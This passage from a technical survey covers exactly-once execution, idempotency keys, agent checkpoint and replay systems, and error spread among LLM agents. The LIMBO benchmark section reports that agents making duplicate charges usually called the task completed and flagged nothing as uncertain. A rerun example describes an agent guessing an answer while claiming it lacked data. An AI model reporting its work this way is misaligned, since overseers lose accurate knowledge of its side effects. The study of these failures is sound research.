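The same doubt arises when nothing has crashed. A process sends a request, waits 30 seconds and gets no answer. There are three possible explanations:

- The request never arrived, so the service did nothing.
- The service carried out the request, but its answer went missing.
- The request is still on its way or waiting in a queue, and the service will carry it out later. This is a late commit.

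The sender receives no reply in any of the three cases. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls such outcomes observation-equivalent because the sender has no evidence at that point that can distinguish them. A service may also carry out only part of a request, or carry it out twice if the network delivers it twice.

An error message does not always show whether a request took effect. In *Advanced error handling*, the payment company Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome of a request as unknown if it returns a 500 error, the web's general code for a server fault, because the payment may have gone through before the fault occurred. A rejection for exceeding a rate limit is clearer, because Stripe issues it before starting any work.

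Message queues have the same problem. If a queue's confirmation is lost, the sender has to send the message again, and the queue may then hold two copies. Brave New Geek's *You Cannot Have Exactly-Once Delivery* (2015) argues that every major queue offering any guarantee therefore delivers at least once, however it is marketed. For each message to take effect exactly once, the receiver has to discard the extra copies or process them harmlessly.

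### Checking before trying again

The obvious remedy is read-back, which means asking the service whether the earlier request took effect and repeating it only if it did not. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put this check in a wrapper around an agent's tools, so the language model needs no change.

Read-back requires a query that shows recent effects and identifies them. If a customer buys the same $100 item twice in a day and the list shows one $100 charge, the sender cannot tell which purchase it belongs to. Stripe suggests that the sender attach its own identifier to each object it creates, which solves this problem. It is harder to ensure that the list is current, because many services answer queries from a copy that lags behind and may be missing recent effects.

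Late commits are a more basic obstacle, because the effect does not yet exist when the sender looks. Li proved that no policy based on read-back alone can handle them unless the sender knows how late the service can carry out a request. Suppose a request without an idempotency key times out at time *t*₀, and the service either never carries it out or does so at *t*₀ + δ. Let λ be the time an effect takes to appear in the read-back.

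Li's first proposition concerns any policy that acts only on what the sender can observe. If the policy always completes the task within time *T* in the first case, it always produces a duplicate in the second case when δ > *T* + λ. The proof takes three steps:

1. In the first case, the original request never takes effect, so the policy can complete the task only by repeating the request, and it does so by *t*₀ + *T*.
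2. In the second case, the effect is not visible until *t*₀ + δ + λ. Up to *t*₀ + *T*, the sender therefore sees exactly what it would have seen in the first case, and it repeats the request there too.
3. The service then carries out the original request at *t*₀ + δ, in addition to the repeat.

Suppose a policy always finishes within 10 minutes, and the list of payments lags by 2 minutes. If the bank carries out the original request after 13 minutes, the customer pays twice. Better reasoning cannot prevent this, because the original payment doesn't appear on the list until 15 minutes have passed, and by then the policy has finished.

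The sender has two options. It can ask a person for help, or, if the service guarantees that it will carry out a request within a time Δ or not at all, it can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and then check. Few services publish such a limit.

### Making a repeat harmless

An idempotency key lets an outside service recognize repeated requests, much as message numbers identify repeated messages within the system. The sender attaches a unique key to a request and reuses it for every repeat. The service carries out the request once and answers each repeat with the original result.

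Lomet (2005), in *Robust Web Services via Interaction Contracts*, sets out what the service has to promise:

- It treats a repeated request as a request to resend the reply.
- It brings the request to a lasting outcome, either done or not done.
- It keeps the reply available, so that it can send it again.

Lomet's example is a service that takes orders. It stores the request's identifier in the same database row as the order, so a single write saves both the effect and its record, and no crash can fall between them. The database rejects a second row with the same identifier. If the service crashes before the database commits the row, no trace of the request remains, and the service treats the repeat as new. If it crashes afterwards, the database rejects the repeat, and the service rebuilds its reply from the existing order.

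The process with the invoice must write the key and the payment details to stable storage before it first sends the request. It saves the reply when it arrives. If the process crashes before saving the reply, it resends the same request with the same key.

Li's second proposition is that repeating a request with the same key until the service acknowledges it gives exactly-once execution if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. This holds whether the first attempt got lost, succeeded, arrived late, stopped halfway or arrived twice. The request takes effect at most once because every copy carries the same key, and at least once because the sender keeps trying until it receives an acknowledgement.

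Real services meet these conditions only partly. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of the company's interface answers a repeated request with the saved reply, even if that reply was a 500 error. The key still prevents a second charge, but the sender does not learn whether the first one went through. The second version instead tries to complete the failed work.

Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key in the first version of its API after 24 hours, and reusing a deleted key can cause a second charge. If a request is still unresolved by then, Stripe advises developers to look up the payment rather than retry with the old key or a new one, and to contact Stripe before trying again if the lookup fails. The second version has a 30-day window. A process that restarts after a long outage may therefore have to rely on read-back instead, even though it saved its key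 correctly.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft updated in October 2026, proposes a standard for keys on the web, where none has been finished. It requires a service to publish when its keys expire. The service should also reject a key reused with different request contents, and return a conflict error if a repeat arrives while the original request is still running. According to the draft, a sender cannot assume that an unfamiliar service will honour a key. Most of the 19 implementations it lists are for payments or banking, so a sender is less likely to find keys for email or social media.

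### Saving the message with the change

Sometimes a process has to change its own data and also tell someone else about the change. For example, a shop's system marks an order as paid in its database and asks a warehouse to ship the goods. If the system updates the database first and crashes before sending the request, the warehouse may never receive the order. If it sends the request first and crashes before updating the database, the warehouse may ship an order that the database does not show as paid.

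The outbox pattern turns the two steps into one. The shop writes the message to an "outbox" table in the same database, in the same transaction as the change to the order. Either both survive a crash or neither does. A separate program then reads the table, sends each message and marks it as sent. Lomet points out that a queue and data that share a database do not need a commit protocol between separate systems.

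The outbox pattern requires no support from the warehouse, but it does not prevent duplicates. If the sending program crashes after sending a message but before marking it as sent, it will send the message again when it restarts. An outbox therefore gives at-least-once execution, and works best when the receiver also accepts an idempotency key. The identifier of the outbox row can serve as that key because it stays the same across restarts.

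### Deciding together

Two-phase commit lets several systems make a change together or not at all. As Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe it, a coordinator runs the protocol:

1. One participant prepares. It saves enough to be able to either complete its part of the change or abandon it, and tells the coordinator.
2. The coordinator asks the other participants to prepare, and they do the same.
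3. When all have prepared, the coordinator saves the decision to commit and tells everyone to complete the change. If a participant does not answer in time, the coordinator tells everyone to abandon it.

With *N* participants, this takes 3*N* − 1 messages, or five for a process and a bank. It also takes three sequential writes to stable storage.

The main weakness is that a participant can no longer decide for itself once it has prepared. If the coordinator fails at that point, the participants have to wait until it recovers, because they cannot determine whether it decided to commit. Gray and Lamport's alternative, Paxos Commit, spreads the decision over 2*F* + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as *F* + 1 of them work. With three coordinators, it can therefore tolerate the failure of one.

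Neither protocol suits most outside services. A bank would have to hold a customer's money in reserve until a coordinator it did not control decided whether to commit, and Lomet expects service providers to be very reluctant to accept this. Companies rarely used such transactions with one another when Lomet wrote. The effect must also have a prepared stage, which an ordinary email lacks. Two-phase commit therefore mostly helps with databases and other services that can still undo their own work.

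| Remedy | What the outside service must provide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | A query that shows and identifies recent effects | The effect occurs after the query |
| Waiting, then read-back | The same, and a limit on how late a request can take effect | The limit is unknown, wrong or very long |
| Idempotency key | A lasting record of keys and replies | The sender loses or changes the key, or the key expires |
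| Outbox | Nothing | Duplicates, unless the receiver discards them |
| Two-phase commit | A prepared stage, and obedience to a coordinator | A failed coordinator leaves everyone waiting |

### How agents behave when the outcome is uncertain

To test how well language-model agents handle these cases, Li used LIMBO, a benchmark of six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents carried out 12 kinds of routine task, such as billing several customers or announcing a software release, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. LIMBO attached a fault to a chosen request and graded each run, called an episode, against a full record of effects. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

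There were twelve fault modes:

| What the agent saw | What had actually happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout (four modes) | Nothing; success with a lost reply; success 90 seconds later; success between 40 seconds and 2 hours later |
| 500 error (two modes) | Nothing; success |
| Timeout on a batch (one mode) | Success for the first half only |
| Success (one mode) | The service received the request twice |
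| A clear refusal (four modes) | Nothing, because of a brief interruption, a rate limit, a lasting outage or a renamed field |

The study covered 25,930 episodes and nine models from five providers. Most of the models ran only in a minimal program that passed their requests to the services. Some also ran in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, which are production harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

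Li counted six of the models as frontier models and two as weaker, and left the ninth out of the averages because its runs were incomplete. The share of episodes with a duplicate depended mainly on whether an immediate read-back could reveal what had happened:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a lost reply | 0.5% | 18% |
| Success reported as a 500 error | 8% | 47% |
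| Late commit after 90 seconds | 56% | 70–71% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models nearly always checked before repeating a request, which solved the first case. When the commit came late, they checked, found nothing, and sent a second request. Repeating the request within a minute of the timeout produced a duplicate in 69 percent of episodes. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating it also caused a duplicate.

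Almost all of those 123 were using services whose lists lagged. They waited for the published lag, but counted it from the error rather than from when the request took effect, which they didn't know. For example, if a mail server carries out a request at second 90 and its Sent folder lags by two minutes, the email appears at second 210. An agent that checks at second 150, two minutes after the error, finds nothing and sends the email again.

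When a delivery was duplicated, the service reported success, so the agents had no warning. Only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate, so even the best models did no better than the others.

Frontier models duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check them. They duplicated 13 percent of those writes, compared with 28 percent when the read-back was up to date and 31 percent when it lagged. When they could not check, they usually asked a human operator. The result depends partly on the simulation, in which the operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes.

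### What keys and waiting achieved

In LIMBO, only billing and one social media platform normally accepted keys. Li then ran four of the models with keys available on every write that was unsafe to repeat. Nobody told the agents to use the keys, but they attached one in 98 percent of episodes with a fault. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent, the rate for late commits from 61 to 9 percent, and the rate for double deliveries from 74 to 7 percent.

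The remaining duplicates came from misused keys. In late commits, none of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68 percent of the 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key did, as did both repeats for which the agent made up a new key. When software attached the keys automatically, every effect happened exactly once in 99 percent of all episodes with a fault.

Waiting worked well when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave exactly-once results in 99 percent of episodes, compared with 93 percent for keys attached by software. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting five minutes achieved 67 percent. Waiting an hour achieved 84 percent, but the average episode then lasted 50 minutes. Keys attached by software achieved 94 percent, and the average episode lasted a minute and a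 half.

Li chose the distribution of delays, so those exact figures would not apply to a real service. But any service with no upper limit on delays would show the same pattern, because some requests would always arrive after the sender had stopped waiting.

When an agent made a duplicate charge, its report usually gave the reader no reason to look for one. In 90 percent of these episodes, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain.

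### Whose job it is to prevent duplicates

Better models help most when a read-back can show whether the action took effect. For those faults, differences between models accounted for 53 percent of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain. Removing the instruction to perform each action exactly once also raised the duplicate rate on these faults from 12 to 22 percent, mostly because of the weaker models.

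For late commits and double deliveries, the service's contract (what it allows and guarantees) accounted for 81 percent of the explained variation and the model for 8 percent. Li added this split after planning the study, so it is weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance. The original analysis combined all these faults and attributed 36 percent to the contract and 9 percent to the model. But the proof about late commits supports the same conclusion as the split, and it applies to any model, however capable. A model can avoid a duplicate by not repeating the request, but someone else then has to finish the job.

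With default settings, the software around the model made little difference to duplicate rates, which were between 26 and 30 percent for the three production harnesses and the minimal program. Automatic retries reduced exactly-once results from 72 to 50 percent, because they repeated requests before any error reached the model.

Li also tested a guard, a layer of software that attached keys where services accepted them and checked before letting a request through again. It raised the weakest of the four models from 59 to 76 percent, but increased one frontier model's late-commit duplicates from 50 to 71 percent. After being told that the guard would check before any repeat, that model asked the operator less often and relied on the check, which could not detect the delayed request. Even a hypothetical guard with a record of every request still in transit reached only 87 percent, mainly because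 it could not stop a double delivery without a key.

Only the service can make a delayed request harmless, so it has to offer the key. The surrounding software should save one key for each intended action and use it for every attempt, leaving the model to decide only what should happen. However, the designer of an agent usually cannot change the services it uses. If a service has no keys, it is safest to wait out any published time limit and then check whether the action took effect. Without a published limit, the agent should treat the outcome as unknown and ask a person before repeating any action with serious consequences.

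LIMBO probably understates the difficulty after a crash, because its agents still had the failed request in their conversation history when they decided what to do. A process restored from an earlier checkpoint may have no trace of the request in its state, so the record of the attempt and its key must be stored where the rollback won't erase it.

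## Restoring agents that do not repeat their own actions

Replay returns a failed process to its earlier state only if the process behaves the same way when given the same inputs. An agent built on a language model often behaves differently. Its state is mostly text: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results from its tools. If a framework restores that text after a crash and sends it to the model again, the model may produce a different next action.

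### Why the same conversation can lead elsewhere

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this removes only the random draw, so the output may still not be repeatable.

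The remaining cause of variation is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A company that hosts a model processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) identifies both causes and adds that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all. A local model that handled one stream of requests with a fixed random seed did replay exactly.

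Setting the temperature to zero delays the divergence. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), two runs of one coding model typically diverged at the 5th token at the default temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. For a second model, the figures were 9 and 32. Small differences in wording can change what the agent does. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning matched until token 94, where it called for finding a particular piece of code in one run and looking through the source code generally in the other. The agent then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, so the runs continued from different results.

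In message logging terms, each model response is a nondeterministic event. So is each tool result, because a file, a search index or a bank balance may have changed. The ordinary code between these events can still satisfy piecewise determinism, but the assumption does not hold if the recovery system treats a model call as a computation it can repeat with the same result.

### Recording responses instead of asking again

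The framework can restore the assumption by saving every model response before acting on it, and every tool result before passing it to the model. These records are the determinants. After a crash, the framework replays them instead of calling the model or tools again, as durable-execution engines do with activity results.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a runtime that finds the right record by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of the entire request to the model, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions. For a tool call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments. If a replayed request has the same hash as a recorded one, the runtime returns the recorded answer. But two identical calls can have different answers, as when an agent checks a mailbox twice, so the order of the calls also matters. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes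 SymTrace, a system that checks both the position and the contents of each request and stops at the first mismatch.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks a different question. Replay therefore needs a rule for such mismatches. During crash recovery, the safest rule is probably to stop, because a live answer would mix a new history with the recorded one.

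Recording takes little time compared with the model call itself. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, measured 23 microseconds per recorded call, or 0.008 percent of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. Even a one-millisecond write to stable storage would add only about 0.3 percent. Most agents can therefore use strict pessimistic logging with little slowdown, although it more than doubled the running time of some older programs. Full replay in Chronicle made no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions. The test covered only six recorded failures with simulated model responses, so it is weak evidence about large agents.

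Saving only the model's responses is not enough to restore an agent. *NovaFabric* (September 2026), a paper on a recorder for agent runs, reports replaying ten runs with stored model responses while sending tool calls to the live environment. Only two runs finished within 300 seconds, and the other eight stalled on network connections and other outside operations. If one of those tools had made payments, the replay could have made them again.

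An October paper on the same recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a replay mode that supplies recorded results from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. It does not guarantee exact re-execution of hosted models, because providers change them over time. The same prompt may produce a different response a month later, so a lost response may be impossible to reproduce.

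### A payment with a new reference number

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a record. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent creates a unique reference number and sends the request, and the bank pays. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.

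The restored agent concludes that it still has to pay Bob and creates a new reference number. The bank looks for an earlier payment with that number, finds none and pays again. Bob now has $1,000. The bank's protection against duplicates worked as designed, but it depended on the sender using the same number for the same payment.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and an agent that ran the Qwen3-32B model in Claude Code, a coding tool with built-in checkpoints. All 10 restored runs made a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The restore therefore caused the duplicates, but the experiment did not measure how often such crashes occur. The problem is not specific to language models, because any program that drew a new random reference after a restore would also duplicate the payment. If the framework had saved the first reference before sending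 the request, the restored agent could have reused it, as with an idempotency key.

Reusing the old request is right after a crash, but people also restore agents to make them try something different. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose a replay-or-fork rule. ACRFence, a layer between the agent and its tools, would record each irreversible call and its result. After a restore, a separate language model would compare each new call with the record, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and checking those that express the intention, such as the amount and the recipient.

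If the agent again tries to send Bob $500, ACRFence replays the recorded confirmation and sends nothing to the bank. If the agent instead tries to pay Carol, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier payment and requires an explicit fork, which gives the new line of work its own identifier. The fork makes the change deliberate but does not reverse the payment to Bob.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model comparing calls may misclassify them. It could mistake a second $500 invoice from Bob for a repeat of the first, or a reworded message for a new one. A crash after the bank pays but before ACRFence records the result would also leave the outcome unknown. The researchers tested the failure that ACRFence is meant to prevent, but did not evaluate an implementation of it.

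### What an agent's checkpoint covers

The word "checkpoint" covers very different things in current agent systems. Wu and colleagues distinguish systems that save the framework's own state, systems that save project files, and systems that save a whole virtual machine or similar environment. They studied five systems in detail:

| System | What it saves | When it saves | What a restore does |
|---|---|---|---|
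| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps | Resumes there and runs later model and tool calls again |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | After each task, by default | Resumes without repeating completed tasks |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and recognised destructive commands | Restores files and undoes the latest conversation turn |
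| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Restores the files, the history or both |
| E2B | Files, memory and running programs in an isolated environment | When the developer asks | Starts a new environment from the saved one |

Hermes leaves files larger than 10 megabytes out of its checkpoints and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. An E2B snapshot includes everything inside the environment, but not a conversation stored elsewhere. No system in the table restores a bank account or someone else's mailbox.

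### Five ways a restored agent can go wrong

Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of the five systems, or 1,735 executions in all, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. After each task they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery mechanism and looked for five classes of failure. One execution could show several:

| Failure class | Example | Share of executions |
|---|---|---|
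| Missing state | The agent remembers checking a file, but a restart has replaced the file with an old template | 67.2% |
| Mutually inconsistent state | The conversation reports that tests passed, but the files predate the fix | 28% |
| Stale external assumptions | A saved list of recipients includes someone who has since left the company | 11% |
| Divergent replay | A random selection of tests finds a defect the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
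| Forgotten external effects | The agent requests a new access credential, forgets it and requests another | 2.3% |

The second class is the inconsistent global state of classical recovery, here occurring in an agent framework. If the framework restores the conversation and the files separately, the conversation can contain a test result that the restored files could not have produced. Chandy and Lamport's condition rules out this combination.

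The results for each system show how the choice of what to save changes the kind of failure:

| System | Missing | Inconsistent | Stale | Divergent | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

LangGraph and CrewAI save one kind of state at a single moment, so the saved state is consistent, but they leave out the files. Hermes and Cline save files but can pair them with a conversation from a different time. E2B avoided both problems by saving files and memory together. Half of its executions still diverged, because restoring a perfect copy of the machine does not make the model repeat its answer.

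The systems saved at different times, so these figures are not a ranking. CrewAI had no stale assumptions because it saved its checkpoint at the start of the task, before the agent had relied on anything outside. Wu and colleagues counted a discrepancy if it affected something that could change the outcome, even if the outcome did not change in that run, so the percentages don't measure how many tasks failed.

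Forgotten external effects were rare mainly because most tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few made lasting changes through an outside service. In the same researchers' experiment with 96 workflows that all made such changes, almost all failed when the crash came after the effect but before it was recorded. The 2.3 percent figure is therefore very weak evidence about agents that send email or make payments.

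Some of the other failures begin with vague text in the saved state. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on context, most often "now" and "current state". After a restore, "now" refers to a different time, so they recommend saving the actual time, object or version. They also found that replays diverged when the saved state did not specify what to do next, what counted as success or what the environment contained. A checkpoint that specifies the next step and the test that step must pass leaves the model fewer ways to diverge.

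### When exact recovery preserves the mistake

A complete log of responses is useful after a crash, but it becomes a problem when the agent itself made the mistake.

Lowell and colleagues gave the general form of this conflict in their 2000 study of failure transparency. They separated unpredictable events that may well turn out differently after a restart, such as message order, from those that probably will not, such as user input. A stretch of execution is dangerous if every path from it leads to the crash, or if avoiding the crash depends on an event that is unlikely to change. A program can count on recovering only if it saves no state on a dangerous stretch, but it must save its state before showing any output that depends on an unpredictable event. The program cannot follow both rules if that output falls on a dangerous stretch.

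Logging has the same effect as saving because it fixes an event's result, which might otherwise have changed. Lowell and colleagues concluded that methods that save or log every unpredictable event make recovery from this kind of fault impossible.

Lowell and colleagues combined two findings to estimate that the rules conflict for more than 90 percent of application faults. When they inserted faults into a text editor and a database, about 35 percent of the crashes came after the program had saved damaged state. Earlier studies of other software had found that only 5 to 15 percent of bugs depended on events such as timing, which might change on a second run. Recovery would then be possible for at most 65 percent of that 15 percent, or about 10 percent of all faults. The estimate assumes that bugs in the two tested programs resemble those in the others, which the researchers admitted was questionable.

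For an agent, the conflict can arise without a crash. Suppose an agent misreads a $500 invoice as $5,000 and emails the supplier that $5,000 is on its way. Any state that records the email also contains the misreading. To correct the amount, the agent has to return to a state from before it read the invoice, but that state has no record of the email. Keeping old checkpoints makes the return possible, but it cannot undo an email the supplier has already read.

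### Why trying again is rarely enough

Luan and colleagues found that rerunning a failed task rarely repaired it, even though model responses can vary. They tested 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems performing web tasks, using one model at temperature zero. A complete rerun reproduced the same failure 68 percent of the time, and up to three reruns repaired 6.9 percent of the failures.

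Reruns also often failed where the original run had succeeded. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Some apparent repairs were guesses. In one rerun, an agent asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years gave the accepted answer of 30 percent but said it lacked the necessary records. The agents' behavior varied enough between runs to make exact recovery unreliable, but the variation seldom corrected the error. A higher temperature might produce more alternatives, but the researchers did not test this.

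Luan and colleagues then used SymTrace to replay the recorded history up to the suspected error and continue live from there. Without correction, the same failure returned 81 percent of the time. With an instruction based on the visible symptom, such as telling a looping agent to take a step that made progress, a single attempt repaired 20 percent of the failures. A single attempt from a randomly chosen step, without evidence about the symptom, repaired 3.7 percent. Because the experiment changed both the restart step and the instruction, the effect of each can't be separated.

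*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, so recovery may have to go back a long way. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was faulty, and a restored agent would have followed it again. A language model made these judgements from the records, and nobody reran the agents to confirm them.

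### Carrying back a memory of the failed attempt

*AgentRewind* combines exact replay with a deliberate change at the end of it. The system saves the conversation and the project files together at every model decision. The agent has one tool for listing earlier checkpoints and another for returning to one. To use the second, it must write a note about what it has learned, such as which assumptions proved false. The return then works as follows:

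1. The system ends the current attempt and starts a new process.
2. It restores the files and rebuilds the earlier conversation from recorded model responses and tool results, without calling the model or running the tools again.
3. It adds the note, along with any notes from previous returns, to the restored conversation.
4. It makes a live model call at the checkpoint, and everything after that runs live.

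In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote files it had to preserve. Returning to the moment just before it ran the program recovered the files and kept the repairs. With a note not to use that setting, the agent then chose the correct one and completed the task. An agent that started over each time also recovered the files, but it lost its repairs and never met all the requirements.

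The researchers compared several strategies on 82 engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4. They also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| Strategy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start over with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
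| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Returning to an earlier state without the note did worse than not returning at all, presumably because the agent lost what it had learned and repeated its mistakes. Restoring the conversation but not the files did worst. This leaves the two mutually inconsistent, so the agent works from a description of the files that no longer matches them.

The 82 tasks suited the method because, after each unsuccessful submission, the agent saw which requirement it had failed to meet and did not have to find the error alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, with the method scoring 83.1 percent compared with 78.7 percent for continuing. Outside a benchmark, an agent may not notice that it needs to go back. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence of the error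 before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7.

AgentRewind restores only the project directory. It does not repeat requests from the history it keeps, but it cannot undo requests that the agent sent after the chosen checkpoint. The restored conversation no longer mentions those requests. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before it sent an email therefore needs a note about the email as well as the mistake.

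## Rolling back one agent among several

When an agent rolls back to correct a mistake, other agents may already have used its work. Each agent is a process in the classical sense, so those that used the work have to roll back too, or at least redo whatever relied on it.

### What connects one agent to another

Agents often influence one another without sending a direct message. To apply the consistency rule, the runtime (the software that runs the agents) has to treat every such influence as a message with a sending and a receiving end:

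| Channel | Sending | Receiving | What the runtime has to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | An agent sends it | The text enters another agent's conversation | Which message each agent received |
| Shared file | An agent writes a version | Another agent reads that version | The version read |
| Shared memory | An agent stores an entry | Another agent's search returns it | The entries returned |
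| Ticket | An agent changes its text or status | Another agent acts on the change | The version acted on |

Some dependencies involve no content. If an agent starts work because a ticket says "ready", undoing that status removes the reason for the work. An agent that searches the shared memory and finds nothing depends on the absence of an entry, so adding one later can make the agent's work out of date.

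Recovery can follow only the dependencies that the runtime has recorded. If the runtime logs only direct messages, it will not record that one agent read a false figure another agent had saved in a shared file. Rolling back the agent that saved the figure will then leave it in the work of the agent that read it.

### A misread figure passes through three agents

A researcher, a writer and a publisher, all language-model agents, start work at minute 0. At minute 8, the researcher misreads a figure in a source. It sends the figure to the writer at minute 10, and the writer uses it in one paragraph of an article. The writer sends the draft to the publisher at minute 25, and the publisher posts it at minute 30. Each agent then moves on to a second article on another subject. Someone discovers the error at minute 40.

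The simplest response is to roll back whole agents. If each agent saved its state before every step, it can return to the moment just before the error reached it:

| Agent | Returns to just before | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Minute 8 | 32 minutes |
| Writer | Minute 10 | 30 minutes |
| Publisher | Minute 25 | 15 minutes |

The group loses 77 agent-minutes of work, including everything it has done on the second article. The alternative is to redo only the affected items:

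| Item | Relies on the false figure? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's note | Yes | Read the source again |
| Paragraph with the figure | Yes | Rewrite it |
| Rest of the first article | No | Keep it |
| Draft held by the publisher | Yes | Prepare a new version |
| Public post | Yes | Cannot be undone |
| Work on the second article | No | Keep it |

If reading the source takes two minutes, rewriting the paragraph three and preparing the new version five, the repair takes 10 agent-minutes.

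That saving can shrink or disappear when an agent handles several tasks in one conversation, because a language model's output can depend on anything in its input. If the writer began the second article in the same conversation, the false figure was still in the model's input and may have influenced the new article. A strict rule would then mark everything the writer produced after minute 10. If each of the three agents worked in one long conversation, the rule would mark the full 77 agent-minutes. Redoing selected items therefore works best when each task has its own model call, with only the inputs it needs.

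The post remains under either method, so correcting what readers have already seen takes a new action. The output commit rule would not have stopped the post, because it protects an output from a later crash but does not check whether the output is correct. The record of the post also has to survive the rollback, or the restored publisher may publish the article again.

Messages in this example travel in one direction, so the rollback ends with the publisher. A domino effect could start if the writer had saved its state only at minute 0 and had asked the researcher a question at minute 6. Rolling the writer back to minute 0 would undo the question, so the researcher would have to return to a checkpoint from before minute 6.

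### How errors spread in real groups

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on faults between agents. They ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 web, office and programming tasks. In most runs, they deliberately dropped, delayed, replayed or altered a message between two agents. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 89.4 percent had a recorded effect on the group's later work, and 80.2 percent ended in task failure.

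Among the 8,335 of these failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent continued without an immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 percent when a message arrived readable but incomplete, and 26.3 percent when its content was altered. It was zero when the final hand-off of evidence was lost or late, because the missing message was itself a sign. A misread figure is more like altered content, since it arrives in a normal message.

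The failure rates partly reflect the scoring, because some tasks required the answer to be correct and to rest on the expected evidence. One run gave the right answer but counted as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were missing. The researchers also caused the faults themselves, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in normal use.

The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the choice of model. When evidence had a second, direct route to the agent that made the final decision, 53.0 percent of the runs with faults succeeded. In the two arrangements without that route, 3.3 and 3.2 percent did. Changing the model turned at most 4.5 percent of failures into successes. But the second route made almost no difference to faults that occurred before the routes split. In the example, a direct route from the researcher to the publisher would have carried the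 same wrong figure.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced errors that had not been introduced deliberately in 95 failed runs. An error typically passed through five recorded steps before the run failed. Most often, one agent formed a false belief in its working state and passed it to another agent, and the belief then shaped an action. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question. In 34 runs, agents responded to the error, for example by retrying or making a new plan, but no response removed the whole error and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying belief.

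Discussion between agents can also create errors. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Many failures appeared only after the agents first saw one another's answers. Some groups agreed too early, and some suppressed a correct minority answer. Such discussions are hard to undo selectively because, if every agent reads all the first-round answers, withdrawing one affects every agent's second answer.

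### Saving and checking at hand-offs

Agents can limit the spread by coordinating checkpoints at hand-offs. The sender and receiver both save their states, along with any shared files involved, just before the receiver reads the new material. The receiver then never has to undo anything it did before the material arrived. If the agents do this for every message and every shared item, no zigzag cycle can form, so the domino effect cannot occur.

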